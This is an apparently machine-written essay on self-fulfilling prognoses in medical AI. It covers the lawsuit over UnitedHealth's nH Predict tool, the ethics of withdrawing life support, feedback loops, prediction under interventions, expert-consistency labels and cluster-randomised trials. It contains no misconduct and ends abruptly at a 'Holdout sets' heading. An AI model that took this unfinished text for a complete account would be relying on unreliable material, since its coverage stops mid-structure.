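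The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, and others have since joined them. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fell at home and fractured his leg and ankle. His doctor recommended physical therapy, but UnitedHealth later stopped covering his care. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool to override doctors. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports their claims that patients had to pay up to $70,000 to continue their care and that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the predictions.

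According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT had earlier reported from internal documents that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If managers enforced such a goal, the prediction would in effect have determined how long patients stayed.

The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were overturned. They say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Suppose 10,000 denials lead to 20 appeals, and 18 of those (90%) succeed. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 cases, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that some denials were wrong, but a poor estimate of the error rate across all denials.

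UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, the company admits that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial. It denies every allegation it does not expressly admit.

The case is narrower than the public argument about it. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plaintiffs rely on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions, according to *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026). A court could therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without deciding whether nH Predict was accurate.

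In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including material on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. After a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. When UnitedHealth filed its answer that month, the court had not certified the case as a class action, and the claims about the tool remained unproven.

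If the allegations are true, nH Predict could easily entrench a belief about how much care patients need. The length of a past stay depends partly on how long the insurer paid. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will leave at about that time, and their records will make the prediction look correct. If the insurer paid for 17 days, a model retrained on those records would treat 17 days as the amount of care the patient needed. Nobody has shown that naviHealth retrained the tool in this way. The most useful evidence about its accuracy would come from patients who stayed beyond the predicted date because they won an appeal or their families paid.

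## Whether a self-fulfilling prognosis is a fault

If UnitedHealth used a prediction to override doctors, it may have broken a promise to its customers. It is harder to say what a doctor does wrong by withdrawing life support from a patient who will probably never wake. The prediction contributes to the patient's death, but the decision may be kind, lawful and what the patient wanted. The philosophers who have written most about such cases agree that the decision can be right, but disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with the self-fulfilling prediction.

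### Why Wilkinson considers the prophecy inevitable

In 2009 the ethicist Dominic Wilkinson defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that independently raises the probability of the outcome it predicts. Under that definition, doctors who limit treatment because of an uncertain prognosis always produce one. In Wilkinson's example, patients with severe multi-organ failure have a 1% chance of survival if intensive care continues, and survival is likely to require a long, unpleasant hospital stay. If only 10% of families choose to continue, survival in the whole group falls to 0.1%.

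Nobody in this example has misjudged the odds. To save the other nine patients, doctors would have to treat 900 whose families had decided against it. Wilkinson distinguishes what a doctor ought to do given the evidence from what they ought to do knowing all the facts. Withdrawing treatment from one of those nine patients is wrong given all the facts, but it can be right given the evidence, which is all the doctor has to go on at the time.

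Wilkinson also shows how to weigh the possible outcomes. Suppose an early death has a value of 0, survival without impairment 1, survival with severe impairment −0.5, and death after a long hospital stay −0.3. If each of the last two has a 10% chance, the value of continuing treatment is

p − (0.1 × 0.5) − (0.1 × 0.3) = p − 0.08,

where p is the chance of survival without impairment. With these values, it is better to withdraw treatment if p is below 8%.

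However, p must be the chance of recovery with continued treatment, which can't be observed in patients whose treatment was withdrawn. In the 100-patient example, the recorded recovery rate is 4%, which favours withdrawal. If one in ten of the 80 patients whose treatment stopped would have recovered, the true figure would be 12%, and the same values would favour continuing. The moral defence of withdrawal therefore depends on an estimate that withdrawal makes hard to check. Wilkinson calls this the epistemic problem (a problem about what anyone can know) and considers it serious.

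Wilkinson sees a moral problem in how doctors communicate such estimates. Parents whose baby is likely to be born at 22 or 23 weeks may hear that every previous baby born that early died, although doctors limited the treatment some of those babies received. The parents need to know the chance of survival with full treatment. Wilkinson recommends that doctors distinguish this from the survival rate when treatment is limited, and admit when they do not know the chance with full treatment.

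### Treatment the patient would have refused

People who defend acting on a poor prognosis point out that continuing treatment can also do harm. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* argues that even a time-limited trial of intensive care can deprive a patient of a good death for a chance of survival as low as 5%. According to Radboudumc's *Bias in research on neuroprognostication*, clinicians consider self-fulfilling prophecies unavoidable because the alternative is keeping some patients alive in conditions they would never have accepted. The Korean comparison supports this concern, since continued treatment also left more patients severely disabled.

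This defence depends on knowing what the patient would have wanted. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which relatives and other surrogates misjudged patients' preferences in a third to a half of cases. Illness can also change what people want. According to *Medical futility and its challenges*, critically ill patients are more likely than healthy people to choose treatments with little chance of benefit. Thoral and colleagues cite experiments in which the general public chose to withdraw treatment more often than doctors and nurses did, which is compatible with that finding if most of the public were healthy when they answered.

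A patient's wishes can justify withdrawing treatment even when the prognosis is good, though the record would still list the outcome as death. Wilkinson notes that many people would let a patient die despite a 100% chance of recovery if the patient had clearly asked for this.

### Deaths that cannot confirm a prognosis

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* discusses what doctors and researchers can learn from a patient's death after treatment is withdrawn, not when withdrawal is justified. It distinguishes two kinds of self-fulfilling prophecy, which look the same in the records when the patient dies. A prophecy is "transformative" if it changes the outcome, as when a patient who would have recovered dies after withdrawal, and "operative" if it brings about an outcome that would have occurred anyway.

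Wilkinson had suggested the term "self-reinforcing", because most of these patients had some chance of dying anyway. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, objects that this blurs the difference between operative and transformative prophecies. In an operative prophecy, withdrawal replaces the disease as the cause of death rather than reinforcing it. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for research. Someone worried only about transformative prophecies might try to remove those deaths from the data, but nobody can identify them. Any of the deaths might have been avoidable, so none can confirm that the prognosis was right.

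When doctors wrongly predict recovery, the mistake is visible because treatment continues and they see the poor result, often a severely disabled patient and a distressed family. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* warns that doctors may respond to the errors they see by becoming more pessimistic. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure whether it happens. The European guidelines also work against such pessimism by telling doctors to wait at least 72 hours and to keep observing patients with few unfavourable signs.

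The same paper cites an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for the test that stimulates a nerve at the wrist and looks for a response in the brain. A false positive here is a wrong prediction of a poor outcome. Suppose 100 patients would all recover with continued treatment, but the old test wrongly gives 8 of them a poor prognosis and doctors withdraw their treatment. A new test can then inherit the old test's hidden errors.

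- A new test that makes the same 8 mistakes will appear to have made none.
- A new test that is right about all 100 patients will appear to have missed 8 deaths.

The evaluation would therefore favour the worse test, even if the doctors never saw the new test's results. If they do see those results, they may also act on them and make the new test's own predictions come true. In one review the paper cites, only 9 of 73 studies reported hiding the research results from the treating doctors. Hiding them can conflict with good care, because an EEG used for prognosis can also reveal seizures that need treatment. Once a new test is in routine use, withdrawals based on it enter the data that developers use to refine it.

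The paper concludes that researchers can never rely on the apparent feedback from a self-fulfilled prognosis. That is true of a single death after treatment is withdrawn, but other patients can still provide evidence. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more unfavourable signs recovered well, so most self-fulfilling prognoses for such patients are probably operative, meaning that the patients would not have recovered well anyway.

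The paper recommends research in countries where withdrawing treatment is uncommon. It also says that developers should preferably not train new models on data influenced by current tests, though this may leave too little data. The most direct experiment would be to continue treating patients with a poor prognosis and see who recovers, but many of them would then live in the condition that doctors and families were trying to prevent.

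### Why automation can make the problem worse

King and Mertens define a self-fulfilling prophecy by four elements: someone finds the prediction credible, a person or computer system acts on it, the action can affect the outcome or how people measure it, and the predicted outcome occurs as a result.

A prediction can gain credibility without good evidence, for instance because it comes from a respected source or because hospital procedures require staff to use it. Mertens describes brain monitoring systems that classify a patient's expected outcome as good, poor or uncertain, so staff need not understand the patterns behind the prediction. Staff who use such tools may come to believe the predictions by default.

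Automation can also separate the people who make predictions from those who use them, and King and Mertens quote business advice that recommends this. A developer can then say that the model only made a forecast, and a doctor can say that the decision only responded to it. Neither may feel responsible for helping to cause the outcome. If nobody understands how a complex model reaches its predictions, comparing them with outcomes may be the only way to check them, and a self-fulfilling prophecy will pass that check.

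King and Mertens illustrate this with two police captains who receive crime predictions that a software fault has made essentially random. One sends extra patrols to the predicted hotspots. The patrols record more crime there, so the predictions seem accurate. The other captain keeps patrol levels the same and discovers that the predictions are useless. Similarly, if a hospital withdrew life support on the basis of random prognoses, nearly every prediction of death would seem correct.

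A self-fulfilling prognosis can create a feedback loop even if nobody retrains the model. Each apparent success makes staff trust the model more, so they act on it more often. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. Doctors may know that withdrawing life support causes a patient's death and still make a mistake later, if many such deaths make them more confident in the test that predicted them.

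Mertens argues that the main fault is this failure to learn correctly. Awareness does not remove the problem, because a doctor who knows that a prognosis may be wrong still has to make a decision. But people who know that their feedback is unreliable can be at fault if they do nothing about it. This criticism is more convincing than condemning every self-fulfilling prognosis, because it allows doctors to respect a patient's wishes without treating the patient's death as proof that the prognosis was right.

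King and Mertens make a conceptual argument about automation and do not measure how often these loops occur. In the SUPPORT trial, doctors who received survival estimates barely changed their patients' care.

### Giving influenced outcomes less weight

Prince and colleagues argue that AI could help settle disputes about whether further treatment is futile, provided that doctors or courts remain responsible for the decision and the AI is at least as accurate as current methods. Such accuracy is hard to establish for predictions of death, because deaths that occur after treatment is withdrawn can make a pessimistic model look accurate.

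They recognise that a model could make self-fulfilling prophecies worse by learning from the results of its own decisions. Their proposed remedy is to give outcomes influenced by earlier decisions less statistical weight than other outcomes. They do not specify a formula, but the 100-patient example shows how a simple version would work. If each of the 80 deaths after withdrawal has a weight of w, and each of the other 20 patients has a weight of 1, the estimated recovery rate is

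4 / (20 + 80w).

A weight of 1 gives an estimated recovery rate of 4%, a weight of 0.5 gives 6.7%, and a weight of 0 gives 20%. Choosing a weight therefore means guessing how many of the 80 would have recovered. If 5% of them would have recovered, the true rate is 8% and the correct weight is 0.375. If more than 20% would have, no weight between 0 and 1 gives the true rate.

Developers would also need to know which outcomes to discount. Even records from before a hospital adopted a model reflect the beliefs of the hospital's doctors. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that discounting outcomes would leave the model with less to learn from. They claim only that discounting might make AI decisions no more problematic than clinicians' self-fulfilling predictions.

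They also suggest using large datasets to find patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Wilkinson, a co-author, had warned in 2009 that such patients may be fitter than the others or may have received less than full treatment.

### Presenting a judgement as a judgement

Thoral and colleagues built a tool that avoids the problem of unknown outcomes by predicting doctors' decisions instead. They based it on the choices that 36 doctors, just under half of those invited from two Amsterdam hospitals, made in 25 hypothetical cases. For a new patient, the tool gives the percentage of peers who would choose each option. In the published example, 9% would continue life support.

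A doctor is unlikely to mistake this 9% for the patient's chance of survival. The tool also shows preferences that an ordinary mortality model could hide. Age influenced the doctors' choices most, and in the fitted model each additional 15 years reduced the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing about sixfold. Anyone who thinks doctors give age too much weight can see this and object.

Doctors could still misread the percentage as the opinion of colleagues who have considered this patient. It comes from a statistical model, and the hypothetical cases did not specify a disease. The doctor also has to enter the organ damage expected after intensive care, which is itself a prognosis. If past withdrawals of treatment have made such prognoses too pessimistic, the tool will make that pessimism look like agreement among colleagues.

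There is a good argument for making decisions more consistent, since a patient's survival should not depend on which doctor is on duty. But Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may reinforce majority opinions. They think showing percentages instead of a recommendation partly reduces this risk. A doctor who wants to continue treatment may still feel pressure to conform after seeing a figure of 9%.

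The pressure could be greater if the percentage acquired official standing. Thoral and colleagues note that many medical societies and laws use the professional standard to determine whether treatment is futile. If a hospital treated the tool's output as evidence of that standard, the majority view would help define futility, and doctors who followed it would make the majority larger. King and Mertens describe a similar effect in schools, where a teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may mark the same work more generously, so the prediction comes true without any change in the pupil's performance.

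Labelling the output as opinion helps keep doctors from mistaking it for biological fact, but the model can still standardise that opinion. Nobody yet knows how strong this effect would be, because Thoral and colleagues did not test whether seeing the percentages changed doctors' decisions. Four of them own, co-founded or work for the company that developed the technology. The paper recommends checking the model against the views of the public and patient groups, which could reveal where the doctors' consensus differs from what patients would choose.

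## Changing what the model is asked to predict

Thoral and colleagues changed the prediction target from the patient's outcome to the doctors' decision. Other researchers still predict something about the patient, but specify the treatment the prediction assumes or choose a label that depends less on doctors' beliefs. Developers can make both changes before a hospital uses the model.

### Prediction under interventions

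An ordinary prognostic model estimates P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y among patients with characteristics X, given whatever care those patients happened to receive. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call this the risk "under current care" in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. A doctor choosing a treatment needs a different quantity for each option t:

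P(Y if given treatment t | X).

Estimating this is called prediction under interventions. The difference matters, for example, in a hypothetical hospital with 100 intensive care beds for 200 patients, 100 of type A and 100 of type B. Within each type, doctors have allocated beds more or less by chance.

| Patients | Share treated so far | Deaths per 100 if treated | Deaths per 100 if untreated | Recorded deaths per 100 |
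|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80% | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| Type B | 20% | 20 | 25 | 24 |

An ordinary model trained on these records predicts a higher risk of death for type B patients (24%) than for type A (16%). If the hospital then reserves its beds for the high-risk patients, 40 type A and 20 type B patients die, a total of 60 compared with 40 under the old policy. The risks under each treatment support the opposite decision, because intensive care saves 30 of every 100 type A patients but only 5 of every 100 type B patients. Giving all the beds to type A would reduce deaths to 35.

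These risks also stay the same when the hospital changes how often it treats patients. If doctors treated only 20% of type A patients, the recorded death rate would rise from 16% to 34%, but the risk of death would still be 10% with treatment and 40% without it. A developer who could estimate these two risks correctly could retrain the model without building the old treatment policy into it.

### Shortcuts that mislead

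Developers often hope to get these risks from an ordinary model. Van Geloven and colleagues use well-known models to show how this goes wrong.

Some developers ignore treatment. British doctors use QRISK3, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, when deciding whether to offer statins. Its developers did not account for people starting statins during the follow-up. A person may therefore have a low score because similar people later took the drug, and may not be safe without it.

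Adding treatment as a predictor doesn't solve the problem. PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes blood pressure medication. For one 75-year-old smoker who takes it, the model predicts a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. The difference is no reason to stop the drug, since people usually take it because they have had high blood pressure, and the model doesn't include that earlier diagnosis.

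A third shortcut is to train the model only on patients who received the treatment. A systematic review of models for patients on ECMO found 58 studies, all restricted to people who had received it, although the stated main aim of 11 was to inform decisions about starting it. Dropping patients whose life support was withdrawn is the same shortcut, and it produced the 20% figure in the 100-patient example.

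The choice of other predictors can mislead too. In a model based on the records of 17 million British adults, smokers seemed less likely than non-smokers to die of Covid, probably in part because the model also included lung diseases that smoking causes, which hid some of the harm. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result as causal, but it nearly led France to leave smokers out of its policy for shielding vulnerable people.

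Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state which patients a model is for, when doctors should use it, and which treatment its predictions assume. They recommend using only predictors measured before the treatment starts.

### Correcting for past treatment choices

Suppose 100 comatose patients have the same age and heart rhythm, and a model uses only those two inputs. Their doctors have also seen brain scans, and have continued treatment mostly for patients whose scans looked better.

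| Brain scan | Patients | Treatment continued | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Fairly good | 50 | 40 | 20 |

If every death counts as a true label, the recovery rate is 21%. Among the 50 patients who stayed on treatment, it is 42%. That is too high for the whole group because most of those 50 patients had good scans.

Standardisation corrects for this by calculating the recovery rate with treatment for each kind of scan, then averaging the rates according to how common each kind is among all the patients. With z for the scan result,

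P(Y if given t | X) = Σ P(Y | t, X, z) × P(z | X).

Here that gives (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 30%.

Inverse probability weighting reaches the same figure. Each patient who received treatment t gets the weight

1 / P(t | X, z).

Doctors continued treatment for one in five patients with bad scans, so each of those treated patients counts as 5 people. They continued it for four in five patients with good scans, so each of those counts as 1.25. The weighted total is 30 recoveries among 100 patients. In real data with many variables, standardisation depends on a good model of outcomes, while weighting depends on a good model of doctors' decisions, so the two methods can give different estimates.

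The scan doesn't have to be a predictor in the finished model. Van Geloven and colleagues advise choosing the predictors separately from the variables needed to correct for past decisions, because some of those correction variables may not be available when a doctor uses the model.

### Why agreement among doctors is a problem

The 30% figure is correct only if the records contain every important influence on both treatment and outcome, and if some patients of each kind received the treatment. Schoeffer and colleagues' data met neither condition. A model that compares options also needs some patients of each kind who did not receive the treatment.

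Both conditions often fail when doctors nearly always make the same decision. If doctors had continued treatment for only one of the 50 patients with bad scans, that patient would count as 50 people, so the estimate for the whole group would be 25% if the patient died and 75% if the patient recovered. If they had continued treatment for none of the 50, both methods could only extrapolate from people with better scans.

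The few exceptions are also likely to be unusual in ways the records don't show, as the controls were in the study of 18 American trauma centres. A larger dataset would contain more exceptions, but doctors would have made them for the same reasons. The records alone can't show whether the correction has worked, just as they can't show whether physiology has been separated from care.

Randomised trials deal with both problems for the treatments they compare. According to van Geloven and colleagues, purely predictive methods may give the risk under each option only in such trials. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients, and participants may stop their assigned treatment. Randomising the withdrawal of life support would also be very hard to justify.

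The developer also has to define "continue treatment." A patient's chance of waking may be different if life support continues for five days rather than a month, so the developer has to specify the period and know when each patient's treatment stopped. Censoring patients at withdrawal is a simple way to estimate recovery under continued treatment. Methods for repeated decisions are still developing, and *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) presents a recent one.

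Correct predictions for each option aren't enough to determine what will happen once a hospital adopts the model. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes care without a model from four ways of using one. These differ in whether clinicians follow the recommendations strictly or modify them, and whether the hospital can carry out all the intended treatments or only some. For example, a hospital with 100 beds can't follow a recommendation to treat 150 patients.

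### Predicting pain instead of the radiologist's grade

Developers can also replace a label that records a doctor's judgement. Radiologists use a standard scale to grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays. Black patients and patients with lower incomes report more pain than other patients with the same grade. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, this led some people to wonder whether something outside the knee, such as stress, was making the pain worse. Training a model to reproduce the radiologists' grades could not test that idea, because the model would learn to ignore whatever the grades leave out.

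In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people for training and 11,320 from another 1,295 people for testing, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. They then calculated how much of the racial gap in pain disappeared after adjusting for disease severity. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), while the network's predictions accounted for 43%, or 4.7 times as much (3.2 to 11.8).

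If the average gap were 10 points on a pain scale, adjusting for the radiologists' grades would leave about 9 points unexplained, while adjusting for the network's predictions would leave about 6. The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of painful damage that the standard grade misses. A network trained without patients from a minority group did worse than networks trained on equally large but more diverse samples.

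Part of the improvement could come from the network inferring a patient's race from the X-ray, even indirectly. Its pain predictions may then account for some of the racial gap without identifying a cause in the knee. The 43% figure alone doesn't rule this out. It also leaves more than half the gap unexplained and doesn't show that patients with high scores would benefit from surgery.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes the study as new because the researchers built the model to remedy a disparity, whereas earlier work had mostly used algorithms to detect disparities. The network is now old, and a current one might find more in the same images, but the choice of label matters more here than the network's accuracy. Patients can report pain whatever the radiologist thinks, although earlier treatment may have changed how much it hurts. There is no comparable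 report to use as a label for a comatose patient.

### Finding doctors' mistakes in heart attack testing

The best evidence that a model trained on outcomes can correct doctors' beliefs comes from emergency medicine. *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a 2019 working paper by Mullainathan and Obermeyer that was published in a journal in 2022, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested 2.9% of patients for a blocked coronary artery, and 14.6% of those tested were then treated, usually with a stent to reopen the artery.

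The researchers trained a model on the tested patients to predict who would need treatment, using 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit. They then checked it on tested patients kept out of the training data. In the lowest-risk tenth, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. Testing looked cost-effective on average, at $89,714 per year of life gained, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained. Doctors were testing many people whose records already showed that they were unlikely to benefit.

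The model also gave a high risk to many patients whom doctors had not tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not assume that these predictions were right, because doctors had information that the model lacked. If the predictions were right, testing the high-risk untested patients in the held-out data would have produced 2,738 positive tests, ten times the 266 that doctors had found among the tested. Some patients also had an ECG recording, which the main model did not use. When the researchers included these recordings in a new model, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had one.

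The researchers looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days instead of filling in their missing test results. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart damage diagnosed late. Under common clinical rules, a 2% risk of such events is enough to consider testing. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients, but 8.3% in the two highest-risk groups, which made up less than 1% of the untested.

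Doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in many of the highest-risk untested patients who had no ECG, 4.3% of whom had one of these events. If doctors had recognised the danger but considered these patients too frail for invasive treatment, they would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and helps guide other care.

Differences between shifts provided more direct evidence. Some triage teams' shifts led to more testing than others, even though their patients were very similar. High-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of roughly a third. Across all patients, more testing made no clear difference.

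This comparison assumes that the shift affected survival only through testing, but a more attentive team might also have noticed other problems. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that better care in general should have helped low-risk patients too, and those patients did no better. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because sicker patients have more to gain from attentive staff.

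The training label also depended on doctors' decisions, because the researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then had a stent or bypass surgery. If cardiologists performed these procedures on people who did not need them, some useless tests would have counted as useful, and the study would have understated unnecessary testing. The evidence that doctors tested too few high-risk patients is more reliable because it rests on later events and deaths.

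The study also suggests that doctors considered too few variables. The simple model that best matched their decisions used 49, while the best model of the same type for predicting test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom. In insurance records of 4.4 million emergency visits by older Americans, the researchers again found that doctors tested low-risk patients too much and high-risk patients too little, although those records had no ECG results or shift times.

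These findings cover medical practice from 2010 to 2015 and an old model, so they don't show how well today's doctors or AI systems perform. *Using AI to support heart attack diagnosis in emergency department* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports that a different AI tool was safe and led doctors to use more evidence-based care, but did not improve patients' cardiovascular outcomes. A model that identifies mistakes in past decisions may therefore not improve patients' health when doctors use it.

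In *AI-Enhanced Handheld ECGs to Screen for Prior Myocardial Infarction in Rural India*, Wang, Schubert and colleagues used a model to predict, from a $60 device's recording, whether a hospital ultrasound scan would show signs of an earlier heart attack. Among the 2.5% of people with the highest predicted risk, 9.3% had such signs, about six times the overall rate. The model also found high-risk people whom standard clinical scores would have missed. These results are about detection, and the estimated health benefits depend on people then receiving effective treatment.

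### Why the same approach is harder for life support

Mullainathan and Obermeyer could learn from untested patients because skipping a test does not make the doctor's prediction come true. If a doctor wrongly concludes that a patient is not having a heart attack, the patient may have a serious heart problem within weeks, which is evidence that the doctor was wrong. Withdrawing life support, however, causes the predicted death, so a 30-day follow-up would not show whether the prognosis was correct.

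Researchers might still be able, in principle, to compare shifts. If some intensive care doctors withdraw treatment more readily than others, and patients reach them more or less by chance, researchers could compare recovery among all the patients each doctor receives without knowing which deaths were avoidable. But such a study would need many patients, and even the large Pittsburgh cohort had only about one patient for every hundred visits in the emergency study. Several doctors and the family may also influence the decision over days, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the doctor on duty.

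Even a very large study of this kind would provide evidence only about patients whom some doctors would keep treating and others would not. Mullainathan and Obermeyer acknowledge a similar limit, since their comparison can't show whether testing would help patients who would go untested whichever shift they arrived on.

### Learning from decisions on which experts agree

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use agreement among experts to choose the labels a model learns from. They first train a model to predict experts' past decisions. They then select the cases where it predicts the decision with at least 95% confidence and where the prediction doesn't depend mainly on one or a few experts. They use the experts' decision as the label in those cases and the recorded outcome in all others.

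Unlike a panel, this method needs only one expert's decision per case, which an organisation usually has on file. It is also meant to help when doctors never order a test for a certain kind of patient. Weighting fails there because there are no results to reweight, but the doctors' agreement may reflect good reasons for not testing.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the method on 46,544 calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The usual label was whether the authorities later removed the child from the home, but staff also wanted to find children who could be helped without being removed. Adding the decisions on which staff consistently agreed made the model better at finding cases in which an investigator confirmed the report or the family was offered services. The model remained about as good at predicting removals.

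They also ran simulations using the vital signs of real emergency patients and 20 artificial triage experts. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but some patients who needed priority were not admitted. The models had to identify everyone who needed priority.

| Simulated experts | AUC, outcomes only | AUC, outcomes plus expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate about some patients, random about others | 0.796 | 0.858 |
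| All wrongly turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method handles a bias that experts share as long as their decisions still vary. Their decisions varied in the second simulation, so the biased ones mostly stayed out of the labels. When every expert made the same mistake about every woman, the mistake became part of the training data and the model did much worse than one that ignored the experts.

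Records of decisions can't show whether experts agree because they know something or because they share a false belief. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether using the expert labels greatly changes how often the model selects people from different groups. In the simulation that failed, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other tests of bias. A large shift can be a sign of a problem, but it may also be a justified correction. Developers also have to know which groups to compare, and a mistaken belief about one finding on a brain scan may not affect any group they would think to check.

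Another version of the method gives no prediction when experts usually agree. This could keep clinicians from mistaking a model trained on their own decisions for independent support, but Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians may infer something from a missing prediction.

De-Arteaga and colleagues say that their method would "neither exacerbate nor ameliorate" self-fulfilling prophecies caused by withdrawing treatment, because these already affect the recorded outcomes. If doctors withdraw treatment from 98 of 100 patients with a certain sign and all 98 die, the label based on the doctors' agreement and the recorded label are both "no recovery". Their claim holds if the developer would otherwise count every death as a true label. But if the developer would otherwise treat those 98 outcomes as unknown, using the doctors' agreement to fill them in would put the original belief back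 into the data.

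## Trials, monitoring and rules for models in use

A better label or prediction target doesn't guarantee that patients will do better once doctors use the model. To find out, researchers have to compare patients treated with and without the model, preferably in a randomised trial. Hospitals then have to keep checking patients' outcomes, because the model, the staff and the patients all change.

### How a cluster-randomised trial works

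In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups of patients, such as those in a ward or hospital, instead of individuals. For example, a trial of a prognostic model might randomise 40 intensive care units.

1. The researchers choose an outcome in advance, such as living independently at six months, and define which patients count.
2. They randomly select 20 units to use the model. The other 20 carry on as before.
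3. Staff in the first 20 units see the predictions and treat patients as they think best.
4. The researchers record the outcome of every eligible patient in all 40 units, including patients whose doctors ignored the prediction.
5. They compare results between the two sets of units.

Randomising individual patients would be cheaper, but the same doctors would then see predictions for some patients and not for others. Learning from those predictions could change how they treated the rest.

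Random selection makes the two sets of units similar on average, so a difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance is an effect of introducing the model. In the radiotherapy example, where the AUC rose although more patients died, a trial with 200 patients in each arm would have 120 deaths with the model and 100 without it.

Randomising access to a model's predictions also works for decisions about withdrawing life support. If the model leads doctors to stop treating patients who would have recovered, fewer patients will recover in units that use it than in units that don't, and researchers can detect this without knowing which deaths were avoidable. Randomising access is also much easier to justify than randomising withdrawal.

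However, the trial compares the model with current practice, so it can't reveal a mistake common to both. If doctors in all 40 units withdraw treatment from everyone with a certain sign, the results will be the same in both arms even if some of those patients could have recovered.

### Two trials of sepsis alerts

Many early warning models are designed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a single-centre randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For 285 patients, the electronic record displayed an early warning flag and the system notified a pharmacist. The other 313 received standard care.

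The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Over 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. This is a better measure than length of stay, because early deaths also shorten the stay. But the trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how much the prediction contributed.

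The same review describes a cluster-randomised trial of a machine learning alert at a Thai hospital. The alert had an AUC of 0.93, significantly higher than those of three older scores. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and 60.1% without it. Despite the alert's greater accuracy, the median wait for antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with it (46 minutes rather than 50), perhaps because staff were already quick.

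Both trials analysed only patients with sepsis, not everyone who came to the emergency department. This can mislead if an alert changes who is diagnosed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die, and an alert leads doctors to diagnose another 250 mild cases, all of whom survive. The death rate falls from 20% to 16%, although the alert has saved nobody. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing all emergency patients, or by identifying sepsis in a way that doesn't depend on the alert.

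### Cost, delay and consent

Patients in the same unit share staff and habits, so their outcomes tend to be alike and each patient adds less information. With m patients per unit, a cluster-randomised trial needs more patients than an individually randomised one by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how alike outcomes are within a unit. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 17%, an individually randomised trial needs about 2,600 patients per arm. With 100 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about 3, so a cluster-randomised trial needs about 7,800 patients per arm, from 78 units.

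A trial that large can take years, especially if researchers have to wait six months or more to see who recovers. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the result may not apply to the new version.

Unconscious patients can't consent to a trial or choose a different unit. Ethics committees therefore have to decide whether researchers may enrol them, and the trial needs independent monitors who can stop it if patients in one arm do clearly worse. The objection to withholding a promising model from half the units is strong if there is already good evidence that the model helps patients, but high accuracy is not such evidence. Researchers can give every unit the model eventually by randomising the order in which units start using it, as they did in the Pennsylvania cancer clinics.

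### Holdout sets

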